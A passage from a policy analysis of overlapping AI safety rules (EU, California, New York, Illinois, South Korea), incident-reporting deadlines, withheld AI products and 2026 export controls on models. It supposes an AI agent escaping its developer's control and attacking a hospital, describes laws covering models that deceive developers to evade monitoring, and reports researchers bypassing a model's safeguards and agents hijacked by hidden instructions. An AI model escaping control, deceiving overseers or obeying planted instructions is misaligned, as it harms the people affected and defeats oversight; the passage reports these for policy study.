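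The replies to the November questions could contain the best evidence so far, since the Commission asked both companies directly what they had changed. Anyone using the replies would still have to separate the changes the EU caused from those any company would make after its agents had broken into someone else's systems. The Commission has not published the replies, but if it opens formal proceedings, it will have to set out preliminary findings for the companies to answer, and outsiders may then learn some of what it has been told.

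## When national rules duplicate or contradict each other

OpenAI and Anthropic answer to other regulators besides the AI Office. California's law on the most powerful models has been in force since January 2026, South Korea has its own rules for very large models, and rules in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the fragmentation thesis, overlapping rules like these waste effort and may leave everyone less safe. How far this is true depends on how the rules differ.

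### Duplicate, uneven and contradictory duties

Two duties are duplicates if two governments require the same thing but in different forms or sent to different offices. California and New York both require developers to report serious accidents caused by a model, but California's report goes to its emergency services office and New York's to its financial regulator, so the developer investigates once and writes two reports.

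Duties are uneven when one government requires more of the same thing than another. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an accident, while California gives them 15 days. A developer can comply with both laws through a single process by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so New York's deadline in effect applies in California too.

Duties contradict each other if a provider cannot obey them all at once. Suppose one country requires a provider to search all its users' logs together for signs of an attack, while another forbids its residents' logs from leaving the country. The provider has to run a separate service in one of the two countries or give up a market. The US export ban on Mythos created a similar problem. While it lasted, Anthropic presumably could not have let the EU's cybersecurity agency test the model without breaking American law, even if EU law had required it.

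Only contradictory rules force a provider to build separate products or choose between markets, and separate products do not always resolve the conflict. A provider can easily adapt a chatbot to different rules on political speech in two countries. But it can't show its model's weights to one government's inspectors if another government forbids showing them to anyone abroad.

Contradictions seem rare so far. Wu, in *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*, reports that regulation had blocked few Chinese AI projects abroad outright but had slowed many. Companies often had to redesign data flows, computing supply and security for each country, and some governments insisted on a local partner. The executives Wu spoke to had reason to exaggerate their difficulties because they wanted more help from Beijing, so their admission that few projects had been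 blocked is believable.

### Five sets of rules for the most powerful models

The American entries in the table below follow the legislative texts: AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). These laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. They are therefore host-country conditions for a French or Chinese developer, though they are home rules for OpenAI.

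| Rules | Trigger | Safety framework | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the Commission can add models | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
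| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Above 10²⁶, plus two further tests | Risk management over the system's life; results to the science ministry | None set in the Act | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Published | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
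| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Published, from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly, from 2028 | As in New York |

A developer could satisfy all five regimes in the table with one model and one safety team by meeting the strictest entry in each column, because none of the entries contradict each other.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest rules but not under any of the other laws. This difference will matter less as models grow. Crowell & Moring say that only a handful of models exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

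The three American laws are similar because their drafters worked from the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whole definitions match almost word for word. All three require a developer to publish a safety report on each new model, and all three let it include that information in the model's system card, a document that leading developers already release with their models. For OpenAI or Anthropic, meeting the same reporting requirement in a second and third state adds very little work.

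Registration is the clearest case of duplication. From January, a large developer must file a statement listing its offices, its main owners and three contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day in both states, on top of a share of the regulator's running costs. The filings are a nuisance, but most of the work is clerical.

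The Illinois audit is the one large addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its own framework. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit should expose a company that ignores its own promises, but it will do less about promises that are too vague to break, which was the main fault Stelling and colleagues found in the existing frameworks.

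### One accident, reported under each regime

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into the network of a hospital in Munich and disables some equipment, and a patient dies. The model is on sale in all five jurisdictions and exceeds every threshold. The developer learns of the death and its model's part in it at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Deadline | Recipient | Source of the duty |
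|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, if more lives are in imminent danger | All three American states |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Illinois |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York |
| Saturday 6 March | The EU's AI Office, about the cyberattack | EU Code |
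| Thursday 11 March | The AI Office, about the death | EU Code |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | California |
| No fixed date | South Korea's science ministry, as part of the results of risk management | South Korea |

The American deadlines apply even though the accident happened in Germany, because the state laws cover incidents involving a developer's frontier models wherever the victim was. A developer that has not signed the EU Code has no fixed reporting deadline in the EU, but must report "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act.

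The developer can meet every initial deadline with one short report sent to every authority by Thursday morning. The three states' reporting forms have the same four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. In the EU, a signatory must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

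Reporting deadlines can also start running at different moments. In Illinois, the 72 hours run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and the EU Code counts from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. A company that spends a week establishing whether its agent was responsible might therefore meet the EU deadline but miss the Illinois one. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's law.

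A bigger concern is that the reports must be written by the people who understand what the agent did, and in the first three days they are also trying to stop it. A four-field form takes little of their time, but a dispute among lawyers about whether the incident qualifies under five definitions could take a lot. Filing a quick and possibly mistaken report is better than waiting to settle that dispute, and all three states let the developer amend a report later.

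### Reducing many requirements to a few

Consultants and standards experts have tried to show that most AI rules require the same few tasks. The most detailed attempt is Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, which extracted 127 requirements from five Canadian jurisdictions (the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia) and sorted them under the four functions of a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. Because it covers only Canada, the study provides little direct evidence about conflicts between countries.

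It found 23 overlapping requirements, such as telling people that an organisation is using AI and keeping records of how the system works. It found only two potential conflicts, both minor. Federal rules call for outside reviewers for some systems while Ontario emphasises internal governance, but an organisation can have both. Quebec's privacy rules apply to automated decisions that the federal rules treat as low-risk, but an organisation can resolve this by following Quebec's.

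Etemad describes four more serious conflicts. The first is between testing for bias and protecting privacy. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, an organisation needs to know people's ethnicity, which privacy law may stop it from collecting. The second is between publishing how a visa system makes decisions and preventing applicants from gaming it. The third is a mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, a system generally cannot satisfy several common definitions at the same time. The fourth is that making a system fairer can make it less accurate. All four can arise under the laws of a single country, so harmonising national rules would not resolve them.

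The study also uses data from 15 organisations to estimate the work involved in complying with each jurisdiction's rules separately. Assessing one system this way took 12 to 16 weeks, produced three to five sets of documents whose content overlapped by 60 to 70 per cent, and still missed an average of 15 per cent of the requirements. The missed requirements are the most worrying result, since they suggest that repetition makes people careless. Etemad puts the work at 192 to 256 hours, which is only two days a week for one person. The study's claim that a unified approach takes half as long comes from illustrative scenarios, and Etemad's company promotes the approach. The organisations were also users of AI, whose problems are quite unlike those of a developer guarding model weights.

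Such maps leave out differences in legal force and scope. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the EU AI Act with the same American framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Dhiman points out that the Act is binding law, the American framework is voluntary advice, and the ISO document is a standard for which a company can buy certification, so tables that match their clauses wrongly imply that the three are nearly interchangeable. The Act also covers a particular system and its intended use, while the ISO standard covers how an organisation runs itself. A company could therefore hold a valid ISO certificate and still sell a system that breaks the Act.

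Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether its use appears on a list. Under the American NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the organisation measures the risk in context. The same hiring tool could therefore be high-risk under the Act and low-risk under the framework, and a table that pairs the two clauses as equivalent would hide this difference.

A map of the rules can just as easily hide differences in the strength of a duty. Putting the EU Code and the Illinois law in one row labelled "outside review" would be accurate but misleading. Under the Code, outsiders test what the model can do, while in Illinois they check whether the company followed its own procedures. A company would not learn anything new from passing the Illinois audit about whether its model can help someone make a virus.

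### The 590,000 engineering hours

Critics of foreign rules often cite a much larger burden. Wooster (2026), in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, writes that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 engineers working for a year on "compliance documentation". According to Wooster, these engineers were completing paperwork for a foreign regulator rather than "hardening AI safety systems". If that were right, it would be strong evidence for the fragmentation thesis.

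Wooster credits the number to a factsheet from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. But the number comes from Meta (2024), which said in its first compliance report under the Act that "more than 590,000 hours of engineering and technical work" had gone into changing its products over two years.

So the hours were spread over two years and went mostly into products. Meta's engineers built screens that let Europeans keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate, connected WhatsApp to rival messaging services, and made it easier for people to move their data elsewhere. The Digital Markets Act was meant to produce these changes, whether or not they were worth the money. It is a competition law for the largest online platforms and has nothing to do with whether an AI model is dangerous.

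Meta described the hours as over six decades of engineering work, which is correct only if one engineer works 24 hours a day, every day. At Wooster's rate of about 1,660 hours a year, they come to 355 years of work, or roughly 178 full-time engineers over the two years. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023. It also said that more than 11,000 of them had worked on compliance, but if they had shared the engineering hours equally, each would have worked about 54 hours.

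Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Meta's. Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025) reports that Google assigned about 3,000 people full-time for two years to one article of the Act. That would be around 10 million hours, or 17 times Meta's total for the whole law. Google may have had a harder job, or the two companies may have counted differently, but nobody outside them has checked the figures.

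CCIA's own totals cover several laws. CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025) puts compliance costs at $430 million a year for a large American company, or $2.2 billion for the five largest. A later announcement, CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, attributes about $1 billion of the $2.2 billion to the Digital Markets Act and $750 million to the Digital Services Act. The announcement's headline figure of up to $97.6 billion also includes lost revenue. CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* gives a figure of up to $50 billion, which is only as reliable as its assumption that companies spend 2 per cent of their worldwide revenue on compliance.

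The estimates that do concern AI law have less evidence behind them. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's costs because they supply most of the models Europeans use. That is probably true, but the paper doesn't measure those costs.

None of this shows that compliance takes people away from safety work. Engineers who build consent screens would not otherwise be testing whether a model can design a pathogen. The concern makes more sense for AI laws, because the few people who can test for dangerous capabilities are likely to be the ones explaining their tests to regulators. But legal duties could also add safety staff, since a head of safety can cite the risk of a fine when asking to hire. No leading developer has published how its safety staff divide their time, so neither argument can be tested. The AI Office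 could ask for this information, since it already sends these companies questions about their safety practices.

### What a second regulator can catch

Supporters of varied rules reply that a second regulator may catch what the first one misses, and differences in how the rules define an incident support this argument. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the EU Code has to report the theft within five days. California, New York and Illinois count theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so regulators there might never learn of it, even though the thieves could be running the model without safeguards.

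The states require a report if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm has followed. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mostly on harm that has already happened, so deception that has caused no harm would probably not qualify.

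Large developers must also send each of these states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. For addressing loss of control, these summaries may be more useful than another report at launch. It is still disputed whether EU law covers models that never leave the company.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the differences matter. OpenAI notified the EU, but it might not have had to notify any of the states, even if all three state laws had been in force. Nobody was injured, so the laws might have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the laws describe.

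This argument works only for rules that differ. Three states using the same template have the same gap on stolen weights, and a developer could report to all three without closing it. The EU and California together cover more than either does alone. New York's shorter deadline adds something to California's law, and Illinois's audit adds more. A fourth state that copied the template would add almost nothing, though its office might read the reports more carefully.

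Having different rules also helps little if regulators don't share what they learn. The Illinois law allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and California's is similar. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include the EU's AI Office. If thieves stole a model's weights and the AI Office learned of it first, a call from that office would be the quickest way to protect people in Illinois, but no reporting deadline guarantees that it would call.

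### Sharing forms, tests and audits

A common reporting form would be the easiest fix. The American states already use the same four fields, and the EU could accept them for its first report. A common form would save lawyers some work and make incidents easier to compare. The governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, and settling on the narrowest definition to get a deal would be a mistake.

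Sharing evaluations spares a company from running similar tests for several governments. It also limits the number of outsiders with deep access to the model, each of whom is a security risk. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release, and each could draw its own conclusions from the results. But a flaw in a shared test could mislead every government that relies on it. Regulators could reduce that danger by sharing the expensive tests and letting each country add a few of its own.

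Mutual recognition goes further. One country accepts another's test or certificate as meeting its own rule, even if it would have tested or certified differently. The three American laws contain a one-way version, in which a state can designate a federal rule as equivalent and a developer that follows it has then met the state's requirement. In California and New York this covers only incident reports, and New York still requires a copy. In Illinois it can cover the whole law, provided the federal rule also requires independent audits. None of the three laws lets a state accept a foreign rule, so even a thorough report filed with the EU has no legal effect in California.

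The Medical Device Single Audit Program, run by Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, is a working precedent. It has been fully operational since 2017. A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation approved by the regulators to check its quality system once, against an international standard and the requirements of each country where it sells. All five regulators can use the report. Canada has required the audit for most devices since 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

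The programme works partly because the regulators share only an audit of how the company operates, and each still decides for itself whether a device such as a pacemaker may go on sale. A similar programme for AI could combine the checks on security, incident response and internal testing, while the EU and South Korea kept their own powers to stop a model. It could start with the Illinois audit and add a supplement for each additional country that joined.

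Device regulators had an agreed international standard for quality systems before they began. AI developers have no such standard for containing a model during a test, so an auditor would have to judge each company against its own promises. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and existing rules, though each is reasonable, may together force them to choose between two regulators. For example, someone whom a developer pays for a yearly audit in Illinois would seem to fail the Commission's twelve-month independence test for examining models.

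A certificate from one approved private body lets a medical device manufacturer sell across the EU. The French company PIP held such a certificate while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and women in many countries received them before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The certifier had announced its visits in advance and examined mainly the company's paperwork. When countries recognize the same audit, a bad one affects all of them, so each country needs to keep the right to inspect for itself.

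### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes placing conditions on a company's home country instead of on the company. An international body would set minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI and certify the states that meet them. Certified states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They might also refuse to sell uncertified states the specialised chips that AI needs. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where an international organisation audits how well states oversee their airlines, and airlines from a country with poor oversight can be barred from foreign routes.

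Shared certification appeals to host countries because the home government can enter the laboratory, inspect security before a model becomes a product, and stop a dangerous internal test, which a foreign regulator can't do. One certificate would also replace many separate conditions, and member countries would have the bargaining power of their combined markets, which helps small countries most.

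The main difficulty is that leading developers are in the United States and China. If neither country joined, the members would have to ban the best models or admit that the certificate meant little. A ban would hurt them immediately, and they would benefit only if one of the two countries gave way. The proposal also leaves out military AI, and a state could pass a good law but neglect to enforce it. Customs officers would struggle to identify products designed with uncertified AI, because a car designed that way looks like any other car. The rule would be easier to apply to the AI services themselves, where the supplier is known.

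Certification could still work on a smaller scale. A group of host countries might waive its tests for developers from any country that has competent inspectors and requires incident reporting, and keep the tests for everyone else. This would give home governments a reason to regulate well, and the scheme could start without any bans.

The newest attempt at common rules is the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would seek the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and South Korea, so an agreement there on a single incident report or a shared audit would cover nearly every leading developer. The compact is still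 a proposal that no government has signed, and the announcement doesn't specify whether its terms would be binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore spend 2027 asking other countries to accept disclosure and independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

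## Withheld models, cut-off supply and what users turn to instead

When a rule leads a provider to keep its product out of a country, the effect on people's safety there depends on what they use instead.

### When losing a careful provider makes people less safe

Suppose a careful provider leaves a country, and each use of its only rival's model is r times as likely to cause harm. If a share s of the provider's former use moves to the rival and the rest stops, harm becomes s × r times what it was, so the withdrawal lowers safety when s × r is greater than 1. That happens when more than a quarter of the use moves to a rival four times as risky, or more than about 91 per cent moves to one 10 per cent riskier.

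A host-country condition is at fault for reduced safety only if it is the reason the provider left, and some providers would have skipped a small market anyway. The rival model must also be less safe for the tasks people use it for, since a model that readily writes malware may still be safe for translating invoices.

Withdrawal improves safety if people mostly go without or if the replacement is safer. Withdrawing a flirtatious companion chatbot for teenagers might improve safety, for example, since few parents would look for a replacement. A temporary withdrawal can also help if the product returns improved, as DeepSeek's app did in South Korea.

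Losing a service in one country barely affects cyberattackers, who can open an account elsewhere or download a model. Even ordinary Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT block.

### What companies have held back from the EU

Companies have often released AI products late in the EU or withheld them. The table gives eight of the better-known cases since 2023.

| Product | Stated reason | Law involved | Delay | Outcome |
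|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot (2023) | Talks with privacy regulators | GDPR | Two months after its release in 180 other countries | Launched with clearer notices and more user controls |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot (2023–24) | None | None named | Ten months after the US launch | Launched |
| Meta AI assistant (2024–25) | Irish regulator's request to pause training on Europeans' posts | GDPR | Nine months from the pause | Launched with text chat only |
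| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024–25) | Risk to privacy and security from having to open features to rivals | Digital Markets Act | Five months | Launched |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models (2024–25) | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly the GDPR | No EU licence at release for Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 | European firms could not build on them |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice (2024) | None specific | None named | Four weeks | Launched |
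| OpenAI's Sora video generator (2024–25) | None specific | None named | Nearly three months | Launched |
| Apple's live translation on AirPods (2025) | Extra engineering to open the feature to rivals | Digital Markets Act | Three months | Launched |

Privacy law was involved in three cases and competition law in two. In the other three, the company named no law. No company blamed a rule about severe risks from AI, partly because all but the last of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Act's ban on emotion recognition, which some commentators suspected had held up Advanced Voice, had not yet taken effect and covers only workplaces and schools.

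The companies' explanations deserve some suspicion, since a firm that dislikes a law gains from blaming it for a missing product. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called Apple's decision an open admission that it was shutting out competitors. Apple was also still adding European languages, several of which arrived in the same update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones.

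Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which can interpret images as well as text, from the EU. It said in July 2024 that the problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical, because it found British regulators more predictable. A host can therefore lose a product through unclear enforcement even if its written rules are no stricter than its neighbour's.

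The Llama licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, but not the end users of products built on the models. An American firm could therefore sell Europeans an app that used Llama to read X-rays, but a firm in Lyon could not build the same app. The Lyon firm could have used Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, or Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. Both could interpret images and were available to download when Meta released Llama 3.2.

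### What European firms have turned to

In 2026 more European companies began using Chinese open-weight models, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that companies from Silicon Valley to Europe now give some tasks to DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM-5.2. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and put Qwen into the software it sells for managing products from design to disposal. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. The article also reports that Lindy saved about 95 per cent after switching from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, but Lindy is a San Francisco start-up, so its switch is weak evidence about Europe.

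None of this shows what share of European firms switched. 虎嗅网 attributes the switching to price and the American cut-off of Anthropic's models in June, not to European regulation. These cases are weak evidence that host-country conditions drive users to riskier products.

The Chinese models have done badly in safety tests. In January 2025 Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and the model blocked none of them. Chinese origin does not fully explain this, because Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model failed 96 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a later version of R1 complied with most malicious requests. Agents built on that version were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. The gap is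 too large for bias alone to explain, although CAISI is part of a department that promotes American AI.

For a manufacturer like Siemens, the hijacking result matters more than the refusal results. Its engineers are unlikely to ask for malware, but an agent that reads suppliers' emails could receive a message telling it to send out confidential designs. If a twelvefold difference applied to harm overall, just over 8 per cent of users switching models would cancel the benefit of everyone else giving up AI. This is a rough illustration because companies can add their own safeguards and the models they adopted in 2026 are newer than those tested.

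A host country has much more control over an online AI service than over a downloaded model. The service runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can fix a weakness for all users at once, and a regulator can order the provider to close accounts or tell internet companies to block the site. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall or update the copies, and people can run them offline. An order under the AI Act to withdraw an open-weight model could do little more than stop official downloads.

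The host country can still regulate lawful users. It can require a hospital to test whatever model it runs, and it can order a sharing platform to remove a file. These powers work for most commercial use, but they do almost nothing to stop a criminal whose computer is powerful enough to run a model.

### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, a provider's own government caused a major withdrawal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

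Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

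The department's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

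The company ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the result is right, defenders lost a good tool when Fable went offline and attackers were barely affected. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to model access unprecedented. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law covers such access. A foreigner in the United States counts as receiving an export only if the company "releases" technology to them, and a Fable user sees the model's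 answers, not its weights or source code. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, but under the department's own rules, merely potential access to technology is not a release.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

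On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, and four days later it withdrew the controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the controls in the June letter "are withdrawn". Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos returned first to American organisations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access until September.

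In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for joint research. The filter changed safeguards for users in every country on a known date. No host country's AI safety rule has visibly done as much. It is doubtful that the filter made anyone much safer, given what the other models could already do.

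In the same month, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirms that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release. In both cases the pressure came from the home government, and no European rule was involved.

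### China's draft export controls

China may soon have a similar power over its own models. Chinese officials began talks with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance in June 2026. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry warned that tighter controls would limit the use of Chinese AI abroad.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Some would become illegal to export, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists among the proposed bans the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Other technologies, including AI that helps to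 find software vulnerabilities, would need an export licence.

According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft's tests for large models include training compute of 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments. The draft does not identify which rankings count, so a company might not know whether it needs a licence until a ranking is published.

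China's Ministry of Commerce mainly asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) give the ministry's answers for the usual ways of selling a model abroad.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website, software subscription or programming interface | Outside the controls |
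| As a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the controls |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| As an open-source release | Automatic licence; technology already public is exempt |
| Deployed locally abroad in other ways | Licence needed |

The American order treated a foreigner's online access as an export, while China's draft leaves online access unrestricted and controls the movement of the model itself. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that China's approach keeps research and intellectual property in the country while companies sell access abroad.

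A European customer can protect its data and its supply by running a model on its own hardware, but a licence requirement could make this harder for the strongest Chinese models. Online access stays easy, but it can mean sending prompts to a company in China. The South Korean privacy commission objected to DeepSeek's app for this reason.

The draft is milder in practice than this suggests, because open-source releases would get a licence almost as soon as the company applied. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers, including licences for foreigners to use Chinese technology abroad. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) notes that each company decides for itself whether it must register a transfer. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop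 its AI from going global* (2026). The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November.

A ministry that issues licences automatically this year can still start questioning applicants next year. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* had advised users in July not to assume that every future Chinese release would be open. Models already downloaded will keep working, but they will fall behind as newer ones appear.

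### What a cut-off does to the host's bargaining power

A host's threat to close its market is weaker if the provider might lose that market anyway. In the invented example used earlier, six small countries with a common rule were together worth $180 million to a provider, enough to justify a worldwide change costing $150 million. If the provider expected its home government to bar it from those countries for a quarter of the time, they would be worth only $135 million, and it would leave. It would still make the change if it expected to be barred for only 19 days a year, or if the market were worth $400 million and it expected to be barred for a quarter of the time.

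The effect on the host's willingness to enforce its own rules is probably larger. A government whose hospitals and banks have just lost a model overnight will hesitate to cut them off again by suspending it over a missing risk report, and the provider knows this. The provider also has to put its home government first, because that government can close every market to it at once. A home government could cut access in retaliation for a fine, although there is no sign that the June order was retaliation.

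At the G7 summit in June, with Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies in the room, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt the AI companies as well as their European customers. He was right about the companies, since customers who fear a cut-off have a reason to build on something else.

Users who lose access to an American model could turn to a European model or an open-weight one. Having an alternative helps a host country bargain with American providers, because losing them would do less harm. But the host gains little power over the alternative's developer if that developer earns nothing from free downloads and has no local business to fine. European developers are easier to regulate, but their models have not yet matched the leading American ones. The economist Alicia García-Herrero thinks Chinese open models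 are now more attractive to Europe than ever, but warns that Europe cannot depend on them.

Supporters of host-country conditions can instead argue that the June order strengthens their case. If foreign governments can switch off a model that banks and hospitals rely on, hosts have a stronger reason to make continuity of service a condition of entry. They could require a provider to give notice before withdrawing a model, keep an older version running, and let customers take their data elsewhere. As a precedent, EU financial law has required banks since January 2025 to have exit plans for the technology services behind their critical functions.

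The argument is sound for commercial withdrawals, where the provider is free to keep a promise. It is much weaker when the provider's home government orders the withdrawal. Anthropic had no advance notice to pass on, and no European contract could have allowed it to defy the order. A host might ask for a copy of the weights to hold in reserve, but sending it could require an export licence from the US or Chinese government, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

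Host countries would do better to place most of the duty on the organisations that use the models. A hospital could keep a second system ready, preferably from another country or on its own machines, and practise switching to it. The rule should require the hospital to test the reserve model as carefully as the main one. Otherwise the hospital will probably choose whichever model is cheapest to run, and won't learn how well that model resists hijacking until it is in use during an outage.

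## What trade agreements allow a host country to demand

Nearly every host country has promised other governments to let their companies sell services to its people, and a condition on foreign AI providers can break that promise. Only a government can bring a case, so a provider that objects to a safety test must persuade its home country to complain. Trade law permits a wide range of safety rules that treat all companies alike. The United States can also threaten tariffs, whether or not the host has broken an agreement.

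### The WTO's agreement on services

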